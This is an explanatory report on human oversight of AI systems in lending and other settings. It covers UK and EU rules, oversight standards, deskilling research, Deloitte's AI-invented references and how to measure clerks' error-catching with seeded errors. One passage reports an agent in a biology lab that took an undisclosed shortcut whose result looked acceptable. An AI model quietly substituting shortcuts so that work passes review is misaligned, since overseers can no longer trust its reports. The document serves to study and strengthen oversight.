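The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

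The new articles also define a "solely" automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Data Protection Act's parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same definition. Anyone applying Article 22A must also consider how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

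The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, interprets when the rules on automated decisions apply in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, they apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that meaningful involvement requires someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

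A lending decision can therefore count as human if an underwriter considers each file before the lender replies. Reviewing only complaints comes too late for that, though it may still give applicants the human intervention they are entitled to.

The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the regulator expected to issue final guidance that summer. Anyone relying on the draft's wording should check whether a final version has replaced it.

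Organisations often fall well short of the test in practice. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the regulator gathered information from more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools and found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

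The looser UK law may make token reviewers less attractive. A lender that does not want to pay for real underwriting can now admit that its software refuses loans and offer a review afterwards. But the applicant has to suspect an error and ask for the review.

### The two standards

Neither the AI Act nor data-protection law explains how to build or test an oversight arrangement. Two standards are meant to help.

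The first is EN 18229-3, a European standard on human oversight written to support the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU has not yet done this for EN 18229-3, which is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems that had appeared by then, on quality management. BSI's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), labels the British version "Current", which can mislead because that version is also a draft for comment. A supplier that advertises compliance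 with EN 18229-3 is therefore referring to a text that may still change.

The draft is for any sector. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is more specific than Article 14. DIN lists clauses on the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. Separate clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving the system to a safe state.

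The second standard, ISO/IEC 42105, gives international guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. According to the ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) entry, it applies to all types of organisation, so it should be a better fit than the European draft for companies that only use AI. It reached the draft stage in November 2025, and the German public enquiry recorded in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) ran until 16 February 2026. The standard recommends good practice but does not set requirements, and following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

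### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, doubts that such rules protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input.

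All of them assume that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the evidence contradicts this, because in experiments and in government use people follow bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes introduce their own biases. A policy that depends on their judgement therefore offers little protection in practice. He also argues that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

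Green's evidence shows that oversight is unreliable, but it can still be useful. An underwriter who catches 40% of the scoring tool's errors without rejecting many correct results is worth having. But the lender may buy a worse tool, or use the tool for harder cases, because it assumes that the underwriter catches nearly everything.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators who had not realised that a valve was open. The light in the control room showed only that the system had sent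 the signal to close it. The later Uber crash in Tempe followed a similar pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the safety driver's job. The driver, who was not blameless, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents. The fallacy in their title is the belief that adding a person to a workflow is enough to make a system accountable. They cite OpenAI, which assured users that "you're always in control" when it announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025. In their view, people can intervene in time only if they already know the system, can see what it does and have control over it. But developers tend to provide the means to intervene first, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

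In the computational biology laboratory they studied, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached the result. An overseer who interpreted the output correctly, as Article 14 envisages, would have approved it.

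Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. These examples support the claim that users often cannot oversee agents with the information they get. The claim that users will then be blamed rests more on Elish's earlier cases than on evidence about AI agents.

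### What training, authority and testing can fix

The AI Act answers some of these objections. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so oversight is not supposed to be the main safeguard. Human involvement does not affect a system's classification, so a company cannot avoid the Act's requirements by adding a token reviewer. Article 26 also makes the employer responsible for training, authority and support, so a lender that allowed two minutes per loan file would find it harder to blame a bad decision on the underwriter alone.

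Green's criticism applies more strongly to data-protection law, because there a human reviewer changes which rules apply. The lender therefore has a reason to make an underwriter's part in the decision look larger than it is. The SCHUFA judgment and the UK test reduce this incentive by making the rules depend on what happens in practice, but neither has an effect until a regulator investigates.

Testing would meet Green's first objection most directly, because it would provide evidence of what overseers can do instead of assuming it. He proposes that government agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that research supports the planned oversight. They would then need approval through a democratic public process. The AI Act does not go that far, and none of its articles requires deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. The tests in draft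 EN 18229-3 are mainly for providers, and a provider's test cannot show how the lender's own underwriters perform under a heavy workload.

Training also cannot enable a supervisor to check 900 actions a day, or an underwriter to learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. When oversight depends on tasks like these, the lender should restrict the system or not deploy it, but the law leaves much of that decision to the lender. The lender must notify the authorities of the results of its fundamental rights assessment but does not need their approval.

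Who takes the blame after an accident also remains partly unsettled. The Act fines providers and deployers, but Articles 14 and 26 do not protect an overseer from dismissal or prosecution, and naming an overseer may make it easier to find somebody to blame. Passi and Singh advise deployers to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to repeat its work, and to adopt a system only if the supplier gives them access to its logs. The lender could also record the caseload it set and the manager who approved it, so that an investigator can examine those decisions as well as the underwriter's.

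## What must the user of a copilot know, and be allowed to do?

The AI Act's weak duty on AI literacy is probably the only one of its rules on overseers that covers the clerk who checks the copilot's drafts, so the lender has to work out for itself what that clerk needs. An instruction to "use your judgement" is too vague to teach or test. It is easier to train and test people on specific knowledge, and to give them specific permissions.

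### What the user has to know

The clerk needs to know enough about lending to work out what a reply should say without the copilot. Otherwise, the clerk has only the draft to go on and may miss an error, such as a fee for a payment holiday when the lender charges none. The lender can test this knowledge by switching the copilot off, giving the clerk a borrower's letter and asking what the reply should say.

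A person can judge work without having every skill needed to produce it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, divide programming into writing code, reading it, debugging it and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, but a person still needs the other skills to notice when the code is wrong. Similarly, the clerk can safely forget how to lay out a letter, but still needs to know when a loan agreement allows a payment holiday.

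Users also have to know how the tool tends to go wrong. A new colleague who doesn't know a fee will usually leave a gap or ask, but a copilot may supply a plausible figure. Mitchell and colleagues describe the shortcuts people take instead of checking. Some treat fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in Communications of the ACM, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz apply lessons from aviation to AI. They recommend showing new users examples of correct and incorrect output and warning them that overreliance is common. The lender can take its examples from drafts clerks have rejected. It should replace them when the model changes, or clerks will look for the old model's faults.

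Each kind of output then needs its own method of verification.

| Output | How to check it | What proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as names, dates and fees | Look them up in a record the copilot did not write, such as the loan agreement | Confident wording |
| Citations and quotations | Find the source independently, locate the passage and read enough to see whether it supports the claim | A complete-looking reference or a working link |
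| Calculations | Estimate the answer, then redo the sum from the original figures | Neatly set-out working |
| Code | Read it, explain what each part does and run it on awkward inputs | Passing tests that the copilot wrote |
| Summaries | Compare them with the original, looking for omissions as well as errors | Every sentence being true |

Asking the copilot whether it is sure does not belong in the middle column, because its stated confidence may not reflect its accuracy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models mostly stated 80–100% confidence, however accurate they were. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a clerk looking at a single letter cannot tell whether the copilot is one of them.

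Finally, the clerk has to know when not to use the copilot. One case is a letter on a subject the clerk doesn't understand, because they couldn't properly check the draft. Another is a task that ordinary software already does by fixed rules, such as inserting a borrower's balance into a template. A third is a letter that the clerk could write faster than they could check a draft. A trainer can test this judgement by showing the clerk ten real requests and asking which ones they would use the copilot for, and why.

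### What the user has to be allowed to do

The name "copilot" implies that the human has considerable authority. Sellen and Horvitz point out that the pilot makes the critical decisions, bears final responsibility, and gives the co-pilot duties or takes them away. A clerk has much less authority unless the lender grants it. To use what they know, clerks need permission to reject a draft, take longer than usual over one, write a letter without the copilot, and report a fault without being punished.

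An employer can grant all of these rights in a policy and still undermine them. If clerks must explain every suggestion they reject but none they accept, accepting becomes easier. The right to work without the copilot is of little use if the lender has deleted the old templates. Reporting errors is the most sensitive, because a clerk who reports that yesterday's letter quoted a wrong fee also admits to sending it. If the lender treats that as the clerk's mistake, the next clerk will keep quiet, and the copilot may go on quoting the same fee to other borrowers.

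In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Sellen and Horvitz say that junior crew members' reluctance to challenge the KLM captain contributed to the accident, and they use the case to warn against deferring to any person or system in the cockpit, including the autopilot. An office clerk using a copilot may have to resist both kinds of deference, first by doubting the software and then by raising that doubt with the manager who chose it.

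A lender's target of forty letters an hour can take away a clerk's practical authority to correct drafts, because it in effect penalizes the clerk for every error found. The target allows 90 seconds per letter. Suppose that one draft in ten is wrong and that rewriting a letter takes six minutes. A clerk who catches all four bad drafts in an hour spends 24 minutes rewriting them and has 54 seconds left to check each of the forty drafts. A clerk who catches none has the full 90 seconds for each draft and meets the target easily.

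A realistic target includes the time for both jobs:

letters per hour = 60 ÷ (minutes to check a letter + share of drafts that are wrong × minutes to rewrite one)

If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk can handle 60 ÷ (3 + 0.1 × 6), or between 16 and 17, letters an hour. Writing every letter by hand at six minutes each would produce ten. The copilot still raises output by about two-thirds, but if a manager wants it to quadruple output, the clerk won't have time to check every letter properly.

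### Measures that make checking easier

Good working arrangements can make up for some lapses of attention. The simplest is to set a specific rule for each type of output, instead of just telling users to be careful. The lender might let clerks send an acknowledgement after reading it once, require them to check any amount of money against the loan agreement, and bar the copilot from drafting replies about bereavement. Such rules only work if clerks can tell at a glance which one applies.

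A second measure is to have people form their own view before they see the system's output. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before reaching their own, an effect known as anchoring. The clerk could read the borrower's request and note "holiday allowed, no fee" before opening the draft, so that any difference stands out. This takes perhaps twenty seconds, which is worthwhile for a letter that changes what somebody owes but not for an acknowledgement.

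The lender could also reverse the roles, so that the clerk writes and the software checks. Sellen and Horvitz give spelling and grammar checkers as a familiar example. The clerk stays engaged and keeps practising, but the lender loses most of the time saved. Clerks may also assume that anything the checker doesn't flag is correct.

Source links make a draft quicker to check. If the draft links "no fee applies" to the relevant clause of the loan agreement, the clerk can read the clause in seconds instead of searching for it. But a link that nobody opens only makes the draft look more trustworthy. Showing the clause beside the sentence is therefore better than adding a footnote number.

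Named sign-off makes one person answerable for the result. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page form for state agencies, combines it with several of the other measures. An agency proposing a use of AI must state what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Where appropriate, it also logs reviews and audits the log. Before release, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." In Oregon's example of a low-risk internal use, the reviewer concentrates on names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references, citations and any conclusions, and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong. For repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough.

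The form is short enough for people to use, and it directs their effort to the details that matter. Its weakness is that existing approvals, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, often count as sufficient evidence of review. A clerk who sends a letter unread leaves the same record as one who checked every figure. Oregon also does not specify how much the reviewer must know or how long they should have. Someone ignorant of the subject could sincerely take responsibility, and would then be likely to become Elish's moral crumple zone. The lender could improve on the form by asking clerks to record what they checked ("fee: clause 12") as well as their approval.

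### The invented references in Deloitte's report

Training and a rule that staff must review AI output did not prevent a well-documented copilot failure at the consulting firm Deloitte. In July 2025 the firm gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report on the system behind the department's penalties for jobseekers. The report cited research that does not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

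Deloitte described what had happened in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used AI tools for two publishing tasks: shortening one summary of a court case, and completing the draft citations in the required style from a full source list that the team supplied. According to the letter, every team member had received training that stressed checking output against source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

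The client had a chance to catch the invented books. In emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released, an official proposed on Tuesday 1 July that the department send comments on Wednesday, that Deloitte fix formatting and remove the "draft" watermark on Thursday, and that it deliver the final report on Friday. The official also listed twelve faults in the footnotes and references, nine of them broken links and three concerning page numbers. Clicking on links is a reasonable way to check web pages, but it couldn't catch the invented books because they had no links.

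On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of problems with the report. The list appears in a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. One of them was cited on five pages. The report also used a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support design principles for the system, but according to the journalist the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. A further enquiry five days later was about the court case. Deloitte had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and in three places given the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

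Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who found the errors, spotted the first one without any special method. He told the Associated Press that Crawford's supposed book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He works on welfare law and had never heard of the book, whose subject lay outside her field.

A user without Rudge's knowledge could still have caught it. The team had given the tool a complete source list, so comparing that list with the finished references would have exposed any additions. The user could then have searched a library catalogue for each book, opened the court order and looked for the quotation. Judging the Carney reference would have required reading the article. The report had at least 138 footnotes, and checking them at five minutes each would have taken one person eleven and a half hours, or about a day and a half of work. Better still,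 the user could have formatted the citations with reference-management software, which follows fixed rules and does not invent anything. A user who knew the tool's typical errors would also have avoided asking it to "complete" a citation, because that can lead a language model to invent missing details.

The department eventually checked the references itself, using a table with a row for each one. Staff marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find" and links to whatever they found. Besides missing works, they discovered a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and an article whose two authors' first names had been swapped. Errors this small rarely look suspicious, so a reader has to compare references with their sources.

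Deloitte reviewed the report again under its Chief Risk Officer and supplied a corrected version on 26 September. It maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. The department disagreed that the errors were harmless and wrote that they risked undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis. It asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had acknowledged that its team had not followed the firm's own policy on telling clients about AI use. The notice on the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) refers only to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of the court case.

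The released papers don't show how much time Deloitte's reviewers had, or whether any of them felt unable to ask for more. They do show that the reviewers had a policy, training and access to the sources, and that these were not enough.

### Does using AI weaken the skill to check it?

Rudge recognised an invented book because he had spent years reading real ones. Someone who leaves most of that reading to a copilot may lose the knowledge needed to do this, or never gain it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. Failing to learn a skill is a separate problem with its own evidence.

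The best-known study of deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations without AI in the three months before the introduction with those without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

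That is a large fall for three months, and there are reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. The researchers did not assign the periods at random, and the patients differed between them, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. They had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The centres' workload also nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so doctors may have looked less carefully. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. Even on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the AI. If they had lost only unaided skill, one would expect the AI to have made up for more of the loss. Venet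 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

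| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly once the AI was removed. Some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre study of 4,712 patients, likewise found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve over that time for other reasons.

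Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore be a temporary habit of relying on the software, which fades once doctors stop using it. Such a habit would still matter for the lender, because its clerks also alternate between assisted and unassisted work. A clerk who has stopped checking will miss the false fee even if they still know how to spot one.

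### Learning a job with a copilot

The evidence on learning comes from better-controlled experiments, though over much shorter periods. Shen and Tamkin, working at the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill most useful for checking AI-written code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

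Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
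| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Random assignment supports the overall difference between the groups, but not the ranking of the patterns. People chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway. The groups for each pattern are also tiny. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that a quiz taken minutes after a task may not predict skill months later. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, was far less capable than current ones and worked through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would leave people knowing even less, since composing a question at least makes them think about the task.

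Other research also suggests that how much people think matters more than whether they use AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Their later skill depended more closely on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising competitive programming. Users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to progress more slowly, except those who had qualified for major contests that forbid AI. The contests may have given those users a reason to practise properly, or may have admitted only people who already did.

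### The objection that people adapt

Past worries about new tools have often been wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. On this view, a clerk who forgets how to compose a letter has lost little, as has an accountant who can no longer do long division.

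Margondai and colleagues think generative AI might differ because it takes over composing an argument as well as storage and arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support. A more practical difference for oversight is reliability. Calculators almost never get long division wrong, so accountants can forget how to do it, and nobody employs accountants to check the answers. The lender employs the clerk because the copilot does get letters wrong. People can let a skill go when the tool no longer needs checking, or when somebody else can check it. The objection is therefore strong for spelling and layout, but weak for the terms of a loan.

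We also don't know yet how large the problem is in ordinary workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that companies' data on AI use show much more about how people apply existing skills than about how they acquire new ones. The lender's figures, for example, record the number of letters sent but not what a new clerk has learned from sending them.

### What unaided practice can preserve

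Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. Margondai and colleagues cite research which found that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Occasionally flying by hand therefore does not exercise the skills most at risk. Sellen and Horvitz explain that this is why airlines train pilots in simulators with deliberate faults, so that they practise diagnosing problems as well as controlling the aircraft.

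The lender could likewise have clerks write a few letters without the copilot each month, to stay familiar with the products and loan terms. This would not give them practice at finding a false sentence in a polished draft, so they should also practise on drafts with seeded errors, like those an organisation would use to test them. Someone has to supervise the unaided sessions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the second, after stricter warnings.

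Even honest practice cannot teach a clerk the faults of next month's model, or keep the clerk alert at four in the afternoon with thirty letters waiting. Daily habits may matter more than a monthly session, and software can encourage good habits. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they got feedback on how they used it.

Practice can preserve only the skills that people already have. An experienced clerk will have written letters for years before getting a copilot, but a new recruit may never write one. The lender should have recruits answer borrowers themselves until they can pass the test with the copilot switched off, and only then let them check its drafts. The lender will have to pay for the extra time some letters take, and if it has already cut its staff to match the copilot's speed, it may have nobody with time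 to correct the recruits' work.

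## How can an organisation tell whether copilot users catch errors?

The most direct way to tell whether users catch errors is to put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in some of the copilot's drafts and count how many the users find. The figures most organisations already have, such as acceptance rates, satisfaction scores and training records, don't show whether a user would notice an error like an incorrect fee.

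### Figures that look like evidence

The number of edits users make is weak evidence of whether they catch errors, because people edit for many reasons. If a copilot is wrong 5% of the time and clerks send 95% of its drafts unchanged, they may be catching every error, or they may be missing the errors and rewriting letters whose tone they dislike. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians corrected names and doses in AI-drafted notes, but they also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. Override rates for decision-support tools have a similar weakness.

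Users can be satisfied with AI drafts even when they miss the errors in them. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited at least a fifth of the faulty drafts without correcting the error.

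Training records are no better evidence that users catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in summer 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

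The physicians who received errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of their cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that trained physicians can still be badly misled, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

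Experience helps users catch errors, but it cannot replace a test either. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the 2023 mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### Running a seeded-error test

Suppose the lender wants to test a clerk on 200 drafts, 20 of which contain a seeded error. It should first choose errors that resemble the copilot's real ones, including those that would do the most harm. A 2024 pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, offers a way to grade them. Physicians reviewed notes written by an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record. They looked for four types of error and rated each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do a patient if nobody corrected it. The lender could adapt this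 scheme to its letters, using its own ratings.

| Type of error | Example in a letter to a borrower | Harm if sent (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Quotes a fee for a payment holiday that is free | 3 |
| Omission | Fails to mention that interest still builds up during the holiday | 4 |
| Wrong inclusion | Gives another borrower's balance | 5 |
| Bias | Assumes that a borrower on benefits cannot keep to a plan | 4 |

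The test should include omissions, even though they are awkward to design. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Each faulty draft should contain only one error, so that the scorer knows what the clerk caught. The error must also be fair. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath called for errors that were subtle and clinically significant but that a trained doctor could identify. At the lender, an experienced clerk with plenty of time should be able to find each error using records that every clerk can open.

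The seeded drafts then go into the clerk's normal queue, in random order and at the normal workload. If half the drafts are wrong, the clerk will soon notice and start distrusting everything. One wrong draft in ten is practical, because a clerk who handles 16 or 17 letters an hour will get through 200 letters, including 20 seeded errors, in about 12 hours. If the copilot's real error rate is closer to one in a hundred, the lender could match that rate, but the clerk would then need more than three weeks to see 20 seeded errors.

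No seeded error should reach a borrower. The safest method is to invent the borrower as well as the error, though clerks may recognise a test account. If the lender instead alters draft letters to real borrowers, its software should block every altered letter, whatever the clerk decides, and a second person should promptly check and send the correct version. The lender should first test the block on a harmless letter. It also has to keep the altered text out of the borrower's file and any data used to improve the copilot. A clerk could still read the false figure to a borrower over the telephone, so the most harmful errors should appear only in invented cases.

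The lender should count a hit only when the clerk removes or reports the seeded error. A clerk who improves the greeting but leaves the false fee has missed the error. The lender should also score the drafts without seeded errors. The copilot may have made its own mistakes in these, so an independent reader should check them before the lender counts any rejection as a false alarm.

The debrief should follow within days, while the clerk still remembers the letters. The trainer shows the clerk every seeded draft, including those they caught, and asks what they checked. The answers help to distinguish a clerk who did not know the rule from one who never opened the loan agreement or had no time to. How the clerk works may also offer clues. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a language model that researchers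 had primed with plausible misinformation. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), those who relied on it too much often did not read the task properly and pasted in whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

The lender should repeat the test with new errors, perhaps every quarter and whenever the model changes. According to the seminar proceedings edited by Langer and colleagues, organisations can achieve effective oversight only by repeatedly using results like these to revise how they design it.

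### What one clerk's score means

Suppose the clerk produces these results.

| | Rejected | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a seeded error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct drafts | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The hit rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 9 ÷ 180, or 5%. These two rates give the clerk's d′:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

A clerk who rejected drafts at random would score zero. This clerk can clearly tell good letters from bad, but still sends out 40% of the seeded errors.

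Twenty errors are a small sample, so the clerk's true hit rate could be well above or below 60%. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples. With *p* as the observed hit rate, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *c* as 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *c*²/2*n* ± *c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *c*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *c*²/*n*)

If a clerk catches 12 out of 20 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The lender can conclude that this clerk reads the letters and falls short of a 90% standard, if it has set one. But a colleague who caught 16 may be no better, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of four, so ranking clerks on a single test would be a mistake.

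The types of error the clerk misses may be more useful to know than the total. For example, the clerk might have caught nine of ten seeded inventions but only three of ten seeded omissions. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests a remedy, such as a short list of what every payment-holiday letter must contain.

### What the team's score means

Ten clerks who each face 20 seeded errors provide 200 results. If they catch 120, the hit rate is again 60%, but the interval narrows to about 53–67%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because this calculation treats the results as independent, and one careless clerk or one obscure error can affect many of them. Giving different clerks different errors from a large collection reduces the effect of any single error.

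A team result is precise enough to plan with. Suppose the copilot drafts 10,000 letters a month and gets 1,000 wrong. If real errors are about as hard to find as the seeded ones, and the false alarm rate is still 5%, the clerks will stop 600 bad letters, send 400 and needlessly reject 450 good ones. The lender can then decide whether 400 wrong letters a month is tolerable. If most clerks miss the same type of error, the lender should change the process or the copilot before blaming anyone for not paying attention.

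### What helps people catch errors?

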